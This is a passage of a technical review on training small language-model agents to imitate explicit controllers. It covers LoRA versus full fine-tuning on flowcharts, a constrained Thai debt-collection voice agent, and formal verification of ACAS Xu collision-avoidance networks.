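Nearly all the LoRA agents' conversations reached an ending, but often by following the wrong path through the flowchart. The completion rate was 99% for the rank-32 LoRA agent and 100% for the fully trained one, so a developer who tracked only completion might reasonably choose LoRA because it is cheaper.

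The problem was worst on insurance, the largest flowchart. With Sonnet as the judge, the rank-32 agent scored 1.90 for task success, compared with 4.47 after full fine-tuning. On Zoom support the scores were much closer, at 3.99 and 4.50. Zoom had the most training data as well as a small flowchart, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

GPT-4.1 also scored full fine-tuning higher in every case, but by much smaller margins. At rank 32, the gap in task success shrank from 1.57 points with Sonnet to 0.68 with GPT-4.1 in travel, from 2.57 to 1.02 in insurance, and from 0.51 to 0.22 in Zoom support. Dennis and colleagues explain that Sonnet marked agents down for contradicting themselves or making things up, while GPT-4.1 gave more credit for going through the stages. A developer who relied on GPT-4.1's scores could easily mistake a serious fault for a modest drop in quality.

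### Lower loss, worse conversations

The team also measured loss on 50 conversations kept out of training, a standard check on a language model in which lower is better. The untrained model had an average loss of 2.22 per token. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.89 and LoRA at rank 32 reduced it to 0.81, yet the LoRA agent's task success was 2.54, compared with 4.11 for the fully fine-tuned agent.

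So the model that predicted the dialogues better was worse at conducting them. One possible reason is that loss is averaged over all tokens, and few of them determine which branch the agent takes. Suppose the agent's side of a conversation contains 800 tokens, and three of them determine its choices at decision hubs. Giving the right branch a probability of 5% instead of 95% at those three tokens adds 3 × ln(19) ≈ 8.8 to the total loss, or 0.011 per token. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning was 0.08 per token. A model could therefore take the wrong branch nearly every time and still have the lower loss if it predicted the other 797 tokens slightly better.

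A second reason is compounding error, which held-out loss can't detect because it tests each prediction after a correct conversation so far.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that LoRA learned local patterns of wording but failed to keep track of the conversation. They point out that its loss on the last four turns rose from 0.92 to 0.97 with further training, while the loss for full fine-tuning kept falling. But LoRA at 0.97 still predicted those turns slightly better than full fine-tuning, which reached 1.00, so the loss figures alone don't show that LoRA had lost track of the conversation.

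This is the clearest published case of silent loss in a compiled agent. Neither the held-out loss nor the completion rate revealed the problem, and the held-out loss was even lower for the worse model. The judges' average scores did reveal it, so only someone who didn't have the conversations graded would have missed it. Nobody counted required items, so the results show a general decline in procedure-following but not how many questions the agent omitted.

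Dennis and colleagues don't say which version of the LoRA model they tested in conversation, which weakens the case a little. The model's held-out loss was lowest after three passes through the training data and then began to rise, but training went on for 20 passes. If they tested the final version, its loss may have been well above 0.81, and a developer watching the loss might have been warned after all.

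For each flowchart, the team kept the version of the fully trained agent with the lowest held-out loss. If loss is a poor guide to how well an agent follows a procedure, another version may have followed the flowchart better.

### Is a procedure too complex for a low-rank change?

To explain LoRA's failure, Dennis and colleagues subtracted each original weight matrix from its fully fine-tuned version. They then used singular value decomposition to split each difference into simple components ordered by size. A LoRA add-on of rank 128 can reproduce at most 128 of these components. The largest 128 made up between 43% and 51% of the change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, so even a perfect rank-128 add-on would miss about half of it. They conclude that a procedure is spread too widely through the weights for LoRA to capture, and that better settings wouldn't have prevented the failure.

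The measurement is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The limit applies to copying one particular change to the weights. A simpler change might produce the same behaviour, and much of the change made by full fine-tuning may have little effect on how the agent acts.

The analysis also lacks a comparison with a task that isn't procedural. If fine-tuning on ordinary questions changes the weights in an equally scattered way, the scatter can't explain why LoRA fails on procedures in particular. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a partial comparison. It examined the 32 largest components of the weight change after full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions. They were nearly equal in size, so the change was spread out there too. But 32 components aren't enough to show whether the full change was as scattered as the one for travel booking.

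The scores are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that the main obstacle was too low a rank. In travel, raising the rank from 32 to 128 lowered task success from 2.54 to 2.10, when it should have helped or at least done no harm. Training also appears to have damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, which has little to do with procedures. The LoRA agents scored between 2.03 and 2.44 for naturalness, while the same model without fine-tuning had scored 3.96 under the orchestrator.

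An unsuitable learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, could account for both results. Dennis and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, and one that suits rank 16 may be too high for rank 128. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) examines how the learning rate should change with rank. In the commonsense experiments of *One Rate Is Not Enough*, ordinary LoRA's average accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 77.6% depending on the learning rate. Dennis and colleagues argue that LoRA had already converged, since its loss had stopped falling, but this shows only what happened at the learning rate they used.

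LoRA can teach a model to follow a procedure in some designs. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues succeeded with rank 32, although their model had the rules in its prompt and didn't have to store them in its weights. The safest conclusion from the travel experiment is that LoRA failed badly with these settings, for reasons that remain uncertain. For the coverage guarantee, the cause matters less than the fact that a developer could have deployed the model based on its loss and completion rate.

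### Who ran the experiments, and whether anyone has repeated them

Most of the team works for i14, an AI company in Melbourne, and Simon Dennis is also at the University of Melbourne. The company helps businesses create their own specialised models, which they can run on their own premises or have i14 host, according to a profile by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme. It raised $2.6 million in May 2025, according to VCBacked's *i14* (2025), a page in a database of start-ups. Because i14 stands to gain if businesses replace rented frontier models with small custom ones, the results should be repeated. However, the studies also report results that don't favour the company's approach. These include failure rates of up to 11%, less favourable ratings from a second judge on insurance, and a stronger model with the flowchart in its prompt that outscored the compiled agents on nearly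 every measure.

No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. The closest to a replication is *agent2model*, a free program by the GitHub user kamaalg that runs the whole pipeline and includes commands for rerunning all three tasks. As of June 2026, its documentation described the original figures as "not yet independently reproduced in this repo". The program already blocks training with LoRA, on the grounds that Dennis and colleagues showed it can't learn procedures at any rank. But they tested ranks only up to 128, and they note that a high enough rank would match full fine-tuning.

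Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, provide some independent evidence from a different kind of task. They generated artificial policy documents and trained models to apply them without the text in the prompt. The user makes one request, and the model has to work out the right values and call the right tools, so a program can check the answer exactly. The models were trained on 1,000 to 30,000 examples that included worked reasoning. Increasing the nesting of the policies' if–else rules from one level to three cut the success of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by up to 46%.

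Training on extra material, including restatements of the policy and made-up scenarios that exercised its hardest conditions, narrowed the gap between shallow and deep rules by up to 37% in a newer Qwen model. This fits Abouzahra's finding that models can lose rules their training scenarios never exercise.

Storing the policy in the weights caused only part of the difficulty. When the newer Qwen model had the whole document in its prompt, its success rate on the largest tasks still fell from 71% with one level of rules to 11% with three.

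## An experiment in which the trained model still reads the rules

A developer can train a student model on a controller's dialogues and still give it the written rules to read during each call. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues at the Bangkok company Amity did this for a voice agent that makes debt-collection calls in Thailand, and published the results in October 2026. Each creditor has its own procedure and sometimes revises it, so the team wanted to train one model that could follow a new procedure by reading it. The model had to be small because clients keep personal data on their own premises, where the hardware is a single accelerator with 40 GB of memory.

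The law imposes both coverage requirements and an ordering rule. Under Thailand's *Debt Collection Act, B.E. 2558* (2015), in an unofficial translation for the Office of the Council of State, a collector acting for a creditor must give their own or their organisation's name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. A collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only how to contact the debtor, and must not reveal the debt unless that person is the debtor's spouse, parent or descendant and asks why the collector is calling. The agent therefore has to find out who is on the line before it mentions the debt.

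### One specification, used four times

The team describes each creditor's procedure in a single machine-readable file, called a FlowSpec. A representative one has 15 states, 7 tools (functions the agent can call, such as an account lookup) and a catalogue of 57 approved sentences. Each state lists what the agent may say, which tools it must call on arrival, and which state follows each thing the caller might do. Software then uses the file in four ways:

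- It writes the instruction that the model reads during the call.
- It sets the conditions for using each tool. For example, the agent may have to wait until the caller confirms their name before it looks up the account.
- It drives a program, called the walker, that produces the agent's side of the training dialogues.
- It defines most of the tests.

The walker acts as the controller. It takes a list of caller events, such as confirming a name and then refusing to pay, and returns the tools to call, the acceptable sentences and the outcome to record at the end. It is deterministic, so every training dialogue follows the flowchart. For the compiled agents, by contrast, a language model wrote the dialogues. The walker doesn't enforce every additional constraint, such as a limit on repeated payment requests, so the team checked the finished dialogues and discarded any that broke one.

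The walker always has the correct event because the generator chose it. In a real call, the student has to infer the event from what the caller says. A student that treats "he's my brother" as confirmation of identity can follow the rest of the procedure correctly and still reveal the debt to the wrong person.

### What holds however badly the student behaves

The student speaks only by calling a reply tool with the identifiers of one or more catalogue sentences. Other software looks up the sentences, fills in names and amounts from its own records, and passes them on as speech.

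This guarantees that the caller never hears a sentence template that the client hasn't approved, whatever the student has learned. The guarantee holds even for callers unlike anyone in the training data. It also makes some of the law easy to follow. The Act forbids threats and profanity in all circumstances, so the client can leave them out of the catalogue.

Revealing the debt is different, because the law requires it when the debtor is on the line and forbids it with most other people. The catalogue therefore has to include the sentence that states the balance. As Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues describe it, the reply tool lets the student choose any entry available in that conversation, whether or not it suits the current state, so the student could pick an approved sentence when saying it is illegal. The conditions on tools prevent some related mistakes, such as an early account lookup,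 but the student has to learn to choose the right sentence at the right time.

The restricted list doesn't guarantee coverage either. It limits what the student can say without requiring it to say anything, so a student could greet the debtor and hang up while using only approved sentences.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a similar limit in a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules before the call executes. The system can block a call that comes too early. But a rule that something must eventually happen can't be broken until the run is over, so the system checks such rules afterwards.

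A developer can get around this by turning the coverage requirement into an ordering rule. "Ask about allergies at some point" becomes "don't say goodbye before asking about allergies", and software can enforce that by removing the goodbye from the list until every required topic has come up. The software would need its own record of what has come up, which would put part of the controller back into the running system. The ordering rule also wouldn't ensure that the call ever reaches the goodbye.

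### Training on procedures that keep changing

The team began with eight procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls such as appointment reminders. A program rewrote them into 340 variants with different tool names, wordings, branches and limits on payment requests. The team then withheld one procedure and all its variants from training. The 297 variants of the other seven procedures produced 2,506 training conversations.

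The generator also renumbered and shuffled the catalogue in each conversation. If sentence 12 always stated the balance, the student could learn to choose 12 after the caller confirmed their name, without reading the catalogue. That habit would fail when a new client supplied a different catalogue. Because the identifiers were shuffled, the student had to read the catalogue to find the right sentence each time.

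The generator also favoured branches that had appeared less often so far. In the clinic, such a generator would produce far more refusals of the allergy question than the three or so expected in 3,000 ordinary simulated dialogues. This is an easy way to add training examples of rare branches, but it balances individual transitions, so unusual combinations of them could still be missing.

Withholding a whole family of procedures makes the test harder, because a student model can do well on a slightly altered procedure by remembering similar ones. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) illustrates the difference with small models that plan steps in drug discovery. Fine-tuned models did very well when the test requests were new but the workflows could also appear in training. When the researchers withheld entire workflows, the models produced exactly the right plan only 45%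 to 55% of the time.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without shuffling, varied procedures or biased sampling, so their results apply to the training recipe as a whole and don't show which parts of it matter.

### What the student learned

The team fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 43 scripted calls. Of these, 22 used three procedures from families that appeared in training, and 21 used a procedure from the withheld family. The team ran the same tests, with the same specifications, on the model without fine-tuning.

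| | Related families, before training | Related families, after | Withheld family, before training | Withheld family, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required statements made | 79 of 86 | 86 of 86 | 67 of 71 | 71 of 71 |
| Required tools called | 42 of 53 | 53 of 53 | 45 of 63 | 60 of 63 |
| Correct outcome recorded | 11 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 11 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Checkable constraints kept | 95 of 96 | 96 of 96 | 125 of 126 | 126 of 126 |
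| Scenarios passed | 7 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |

A scenario counts as passed only if the model passes every check in it. The untrained model passed 15 of the 43 scenarios. The trained model passed 40, including all those the untrained model had passed.

The first row gives the number of required statements each model made, a kind of count that the compiled-agent experiments lacked. The trained student made all 157, none out of order. The untrained model made 146 (93%), so a small model that can read the rules makes most of the required statements without training.

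Zero omissions in 71 chances is good evidence that the student rarely omits a statement in calls like these, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, since the result would be unsurprising even if the true omission rate were a few per cent. The caller in each test also follows a fixed script, so it doesn't react if the agent says something strange. The tests used text, so the student never had to deal with misheard speech.

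The trained student failed only three scenarios, all from the withheld family. Each scenario has one outcome to record, so all three must have had a wrong outcome. The three missing tool calls must also have come from these scenarios. Perhaps the student didn't call the tool that records the outcome, which would fail both checks. A developer who counted only required statements would have seen a perfect score.

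Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also sorted the checks by whether the right answer depends on the procedure, as with the tools a state requires, or on the conversation, as when a date in a tool call has to match the one the caller gave. The untrained model passed 97% to 100% of the conversation checks but only 67% to 71% of the procedure checks. Training raised the pass rate on the procedure checks to 93% to 100%. The small model could already follow what callers said, and mainly needed to get better at applying the written rules.

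A larger model may not need this training. An untrained Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed 37 of the 43 scenarios, three fewer than the trained 9-billion-parameter model. That gap is too small to show that the trained model is better, especially as two runs of one model on the same 21 scenarios gave 8 and 9 passes. The larger model doesn't fit on the client's accelerator at 16 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, its parameters would take about 27 GB. The team didn't test compressed models, which might be less accurate or too slow for a telephone call.

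### A student also copies the controller's faults

If the controller does something wrong, a student that matches it perfectly does the same thing, and its disagreement rate is still zero.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues audited their specifications and the material derived from them, and found 11 defects. The most serious was in a repair step that, in about 1% of generated episodes, disclosed the balance to a caller whose identity the agent hadn't verified. At that rate, a training set of 2,506 conversations would contain about 25 examples of the disclosure that the procedure is supposed to prevent. Another repair example, in 15% of episodes, inserted an amount that the caller had never mentioned. The audit doesn't establish whether the trained student learned either error.

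The derived tests exposed both of these defects, along with six others. They missed three:

- Three procedures treated a caller's silence as a successful call.
- Three procedures used data fields as scratch space.
- In 441 of 970 recorded calls, the generator wrote its own internal data into a field meant for customers.

The first of these is the easiest to trace. The specification assigns a successful outcome to silence, so the walker generates dialogues in which a silent caller leads to a success, and the student learns to record one. The test uses the same specification, so it marks this error as correct, and more training would only make the student repeat it more consistently.

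The clinic could have the same problem. If its controller treated silence as an answer, it would mark the allergy question as answered when a caller hadn't heard it. The coverage guarantee would hold because the controller had asked all five questions, but it wouldn't ask the allergy question again, though the clinic meant it to. A student that did the same would pass tests generated from the controller, but a nurse reading the transcripts would probably notice the mistake.

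Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, distinguish two gaps that explain why. Tests against the specification can find the conformance gap, which is the difference between the specification and the program. They can't close the requirement gap, which is the difference between what people wanted and what the specification describes. The result of 40 out of 43 in the debt-collection study measures conformance.

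Some legal requirements fall outside the part of the specification that software can check. The representative procedure contains 35 constraints, but a program can test only 8 of them. The other 27 are written in prose that the model reads but no program checks. The perfect constraint scores in the table cover only constraints that a program can test. The agent also has no control over whether a collector's calls comply with legal limits on their timing and frequency.

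Tests find more faults when they come from a source independent of the system being tested. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) compared how well three sets of tests caught 19 deliberately introduced faults in the same small software controller. One set took its expected results from the controller under test, so a fault could change the expected result too. That set caught 14 of the faults. The other two sets, one based on the written specification and one on a separate model of the controller, both caught the same 18. The remaining fault apparently had no effect on behaviour.

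That experiment used the specification as the independent source, but in the debt-collection study the specification itself needs checking. An independent test would have to start from the Act or the creditor's instructions. Someone who hadn't seen the specification could use these to list what the agent must say, and to whom, and then check transcripts against the list.

A language model might do some of this work. Sion and April had one model write programs and tests, then had a model that hadn't seen that conversation write more tests. The new tests caught more of 46 deliberately introduced faults than the original tests did, and they revealed ambiguities in the specification, though a few expected the wrong result. Tests from a different company's model caught no more faults. The experiment showed that a model without the earlier conversation tests more thoroughly, but because the original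 programs were correct, it didn't show that such a model catches the first one's misunderstandings.

Writing rules down formally can itself expose mistakes. In *One evaluation of model-based testing and its automation* (2017), tests generated from an explicit model found most of the errors in the requirements, and about as many programming errors as hand-written tests did. Tests derived from the debt-collection specification similarly exposed eight of the eleven defects. The developer of a compiled agent could also derive tests from its flowchart, but would first have to work out from free text which sentence performs which act.

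A fault is harder to correct once a student model has learned it. In a controller, a developer can change the rule for handling silence and know that the new rule applies from the next call. The developer can also change this student's instructions, but the student may keep doing what it learned in training. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues tested the student on procedures it had never seen, which is encouraging, but not on revised versions of procedures it already knew.

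### Why LoRA worked here and failed for travel booking

The student learned through LoRA, the small add-on that worked very badly when Dennis and colleagues tried to train a travel-booking flowchart into a model. Both teams used rank 32, the same scaling factor and the same peak learning rate, and applied the add-on to the same kinds of layer, but most other things were different.

| | Debt collection | Travel booking |
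|---|---|---|
| Rules available during the call | Whole procedure | None |
| What the model produces | Tool calls and choices from a list | Free text |
| Source of the agent's training turns | Deterministic program | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Procedures in the training data | 297 | 1 |
| Passes through the training data | 3 | 20 |
| Model size (parameters) | 9 billion | 3 billion |
| Scoring | Programmed checks | Language-model judges |

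The most obvious explanation is that the debt-collection model didn't have to memorise a procedure. Before training, the model could already follow much of what it read, so the add-on only had to improve that skill. The travel model, by contrast, had to store the whole flowchart and keep track of its place in it.

The restricted output may matter as much. In the debt-collection data, every token the student learned to predict belonged to a tool call, so training concentrated on choosing the tool, its arguments and the sentence to say. In the travel data, most tokens concerned only wording. The walker's dialogues may also have been easier to learn from because they contained fewer accidental departures from the procedure.

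Length of training is another possible explanation. The travel add-on's held-out loss began to rise after three passes, which is when the debt-collection team stopped training. Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Dennis and colleagues got even worse results from LoRA on insurance claims with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The add-on also seems to have been large enough for the amount of data. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it covers all the layers and has a suitable learning rate, but falls behind when the data exceed what the add-on can store. The travel add-on had 26 million trainable numbers. If the training conversations were about as long as the test ones, the dataset contained only about 2.5 million words.

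But Thinking Machines judged its supervised training by loss, not by how the models behaved. In the travel experiment, LoRA reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning, but the LoRA agent was much worse at conversation.

The same experiments support the suspicion that one learning rate didn't suit every rank of the travel add-on. A LoRA add-on of rank r is a sum of r pieces, multiplied by a scaling factor. Thinking Machines set this factor to 32/r, which keeps the first training step about the same size at every rank. Dennis and colleagues used a factor of 2 at every rank, so by the same reasoning their first step was eight times larger at rank 128 than at rank 16. But the difference in step size can't fully explain the failure at rank 32, because the debt-collection team also used a factor of 2 at that rank.

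Two other studies cast doubt on a general rule against LoRA for procedures. Elkoussy and Perez trained a rank-8 LoRA add-on for a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for following the rules and getting the right answer instead of giving it dialogues to imitate. Correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on two kinds of procedure left out of training. *From Search to Synthesis* (2026) used about 1,300 examples to train a model to write workflows. Full fine-tuning failed, as the model kept repeating that it first had to understand the problem, so the researchers used LoRA at rank 16.

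The debt-collection team didn't try full fine-tuning, so their study doesn't show that LoRA was as good. No published experiment isolates the differences in the table. A useful first test would be to retrain the travel agent with LoRA on the same dialogues, but with the flowchart in its prompt. If it followed the procedure, the next step would be to remove the flowchart and have the agent choose from a list of sentences.

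## Formal verification and statistical testing of a copied controller

All the experiments so far tested a student on a limited number of conversations. Aviation researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate an explicit controller, but that controller takes only a few numbers as input, so they can sometimes check every situation the copy could face.

### A table of advice compressed into 45 networks

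The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict" if no turn is needed. An early prototype chose its advice using a table of scores covering 120 million situations. Each situation is defined by seven numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. A computer calculated the scores in advance, so nobody wrote the rules by hand, but anyone could look up what the system would do.

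The table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network about a thousandth of that size to reproduce the scores. The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of situations. Because it ran fifty times slower than the table, they replaced it with 45 small networks that together took up about as much space as the single network.

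They then compared these networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. The aircraft came dangerously close in 1.451 encounters per 10,000 with the networks and 1.472 with the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often but otherwise did as well as the table or better.

An average like this can hide large local differences. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables, one situation at a time. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of situations that needed no turn, but in only 57–70% of those that needed one. Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in table versions. The tables in this comparison cover about 450 million situations, so they are probably a later version than the one the networks were trained on.

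### Searching for unsafe advice

A verification program can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. Reluplex, an early example, turns the network into a system of equations and searches for an input that breaks the rule. If the search finishes without finding one, no such input exists. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the original checks of ten such rules on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, although each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs.

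In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the verification program Reluplex to check networks that copied VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They looked for situations where a network's advice could leave no sure way to avoid a collision one second later, although different advice would have left one. Of 42,032 searches, each covering a small range of situations, 3,957 (9.4%) found unsafe advice. In about two-thirds of these, the advice was "clear of conflict".

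The network is less dangerous than its error count implies. In many cases, it could have passed only by switching from "climb" to "descend" at one exact point, which no approximation can do reliably. But some errors were serious, such as reporting "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent.

Proving a rule about one piece of advice also can't show whether two aircraft will collide, because the system gives new advice every second. For the same reason, checking single turns can't show whether the clinic's coverage guarantee holds.

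### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for whole encounters that end in a collision, which they defined as passing within 500 feet with no vertical separation. They favored the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They used backward reachability, which works backward from the collision.

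1. Take a small group of collisions, such as those in which the drone has a certain speed and heading and has just received the advice "weak left".
2. Use the equations of motion to calculate where both aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and discard any in which they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the situations that remain, going back one second at a time.
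5. If this leads back to a time when the intruder was still out of range, the networks can turn an ordinary encounter into a collision. If no situations remain, they never cause that group of collisions.

Step 3 would be impossible with infinitely many positions and speeds, so Bak and Tran rounded the inputs, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This left about 1.3 million groups of collisions to check. Whenever they found a collision in the rounded system, they replayed the encounter on the original networks. If the aircraft missed each other, they used finer rounding and tried again.

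They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Random simulation was far less effective than the backward search at finding collisions. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions and repeated this a hundred times. Each batch averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft flew at the same height, and 0.07 when they were approaching each other vertically. The few vertical collisions were also misleading, because they all involved drones flying at 343 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

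The same method can prove safety. It showed that no encounter leads to a collision when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs before running the networks. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to systems that don't round their inputs.

### Whether the original tables were safe

These collisions don't prove that imitation destroyed a guarantee, because Bak and Tran didn't run their search on the table. The table might also have failed in one of their examples, where the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but the drone is too slow to get out of the way.

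The table was not collision-free in simulation either, and its designers never intended it to be. Pilots ignore a system that constantly raises the alarm, so designers penalize collisions heavily and alerts lightly, and the table balances the two. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) examined the version for large passenger aircraft and found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem. The ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues examined broke four of the ten rules from the Reluplex work, although earlier researchers had proved several of these rules for some of the networks. The 2019 study of VerticalCAS doesn't report checking its table.

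The aviation research is therefore better evidence about how to find rare failures than about whether copying causes them. The clinic controller does have a proof, so if the neural agent trained to imitate it fails to ask a caller about allergies, the guarantee was lost in copying.

### Copies that researchers proved safe

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked forwards from every situation in which an intruder could first appear. They calculated everywhere the two aircraft could be a second later, given any advice the networks might issue, and repeated the calculation until another second added no new situations. None of the situations was a collision, which proved the networks safe for both VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns.

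The VerticalCAS networks gave the same advice as the table in only 94.9% of situations. A copy can therefore disagree with its original fairly often and still be safe, if it disagrees only where either choice is safe.

These proofs rely on narrow assumptions. The VerticalCAS proof covers only intruders in level flight, and the HorizontalCAS proof fixes both aircraft's speeds. HorizontalCAS failed verification when the researchers allowed sensor errors of up to 5%, because the networks could then keep switching between strong left and strong right advice. A three-second delay in the pilot's response caused a similar problem for VerticalCAS, which the researchers fixed by adding a rule against reversing the advice more than once. Failing verification doesn't prove that a collision is possible, since the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

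### Correcting every mistake

Other software can correct a network's mistakes if they have been recorded in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested networks on every situation in two simplified collision-avoidance tables, about 36 million in the larger one. They stored each situation that a network got wrong, along with the correct advice. In operation, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The networks were right at least 97% of the time, so the lists were short, and the combined system for turns was nearly a thousand times smaller than its table. The combined system gives the same advice as the table for every situation in the table, but not necessarily for situations that fall between those entries.

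A neural network may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues used decision diagrams, which merge identical parts of a decision tree, to shrink each 944 MB table to less than 3 MB without changing any advice. However, the networks that replace one table take up only 0.5 MB, and the diagrams store only the final advice, without the scores that ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruder aircraft.

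The clinic could test its student exhaustively if the student received the controller's record as input instead of the transcript. The record has only 2,047 possible values, so a developer could test them all and store a correction for each mistake. However, a system that maintains the record already contains most of the controller.

### Leaving room for error

Another approach is to design the original controller so that an imperfect copy is still safe. Engineers do this in model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The planning takes a lot of computation, so they train a network to imitate the controller.

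Hertneck and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. A later development, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), treats the network's error as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. The original controller plans for any disturbance up to a fixed size, so its guarantee also holds for any network whose error never exceeds that size.

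For example, suppose a controller halves a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane at every step, and the network adds an error of at most 1 cm each time. If the vehicle starts at the centre, its distance from it can never exceed

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 cm

If the original controller always stays at least 2 cm inside the lane's edge, the copy will never cross it.

Someone still has to prove that the network's error stays within the limit. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) notes that this error must have a maximum, because the network's output is continuous and its inputs are bounded. But this doesn't show that the maximum is within the limit.

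### What a margin would mean in dialogue

A dialogue act can't be slightly wrong in the way a position can be off by 1 cm. An agent that says "Goodbye" when the controller would ask "Do you have any allergies?" has chosen a different act entirely. The closest equivalent to a margin of error is a set of acts that would all be acceptable at a given point.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety in two steps. For a car following another, they first prove that the cars will never collide if the acceleration stays within a range that depends on the distance and speed. They then check whether the network always chooses a value in that range. If it does, the guarantee holds for journeys of any length. When they applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, it proved some scenarios safe and identified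 all the unsafe regions in others.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to discrete choices, which are closer to dialogue acts. Rules list the actions allowed in each state, and a program calculates the worst outcome that any choice among them could lead to. If that outcome is acceptable, so is any controller that keeps to the allowed actions, even one that chooses among them at random.

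For the clinic, the rules could let the student ask about any open item or answer a caller's question, but let it say goodbye only when no item is open. To establish the coverage guarantee, the developer would then only need to prove that the student never says goodbye while an item is open.

The developer could also have the controller go through the whole list again before closing, so that a student that learns to do the same gets a second chance to ask anything it missed. If the student skipped the allergy question 1% of the time on each pass, independently, it would omit the question entirely in one call in 10,000. But the two errors probably wouldn't be independent, because whatever caused the first would still be in the transcript. The second pass also can't help if the student says goodbye before reaching it.

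Arya and colleagues' results also suggest an alternative to training a network to imitate a controller, which is to have AI write a controller that a program can verify. In one experiment, an agent had to visit goals on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The researchers trained decision trees on optimal strategies for a few small maps. The trees met the requirements on 58% of new maps with randomly placed obstacles when they used general features, such as whether a move brought the agent closer to its goal, but on only 1% when they used raw positions. Rules that language models wrote with feedback from the verifier met the requirements on 85–91%, and checking one set of rules took a few seconds.

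### Why transcripts are harder to check

A student that reads free text is much harder to verify than a collision-avoidance network, mainly because it has far more possible inputs. Bak and Tran's method needs a limited number of inputs, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ replies of ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list all the sensible ones. The student is also much larger, with billions of parameters compared with about 11,000 in each small ACAS Xu network. Size matters less, though, because the method only has to run the network and would work for one of any size.

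The method also relies on equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft were a second earlier, and no equation gives what a caller said a moment ago. Failure is harder to define in dialogue because a program that decides whether a sentence asks about allergies can be wrong, whereas two aircraft are either within 500 feet of each other or not.

A developer could use a classifier to reduce each of the caller's replies to "answered" or "unclear", and show the student only these labels and its own earlier turns. If the software ended every call after fifteen questions, a deterministic student could have at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different conversations, and the developer could run them all. This would prove the guarantee for every sequence of labels, provided that the program checking the student's questions recognised them correctly. However, the classifier could still mislabel a reply. The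 student would also lose access to the caller's words, and understanding them is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

Working backwards can help find failures even without a proof. The clinic's developer could write transcripts in which every item except allergies is closed, then see whether the student says goodbye. There are 31 combinations of items with at least one still open, and a language model could write thousands of versions of each. The student might never reach some of these situations by itself, so the developer would also have to check that a complete call can lead to them, as Bak and Tran did when they replayed their encounters.

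### How many test calls a clinic needs

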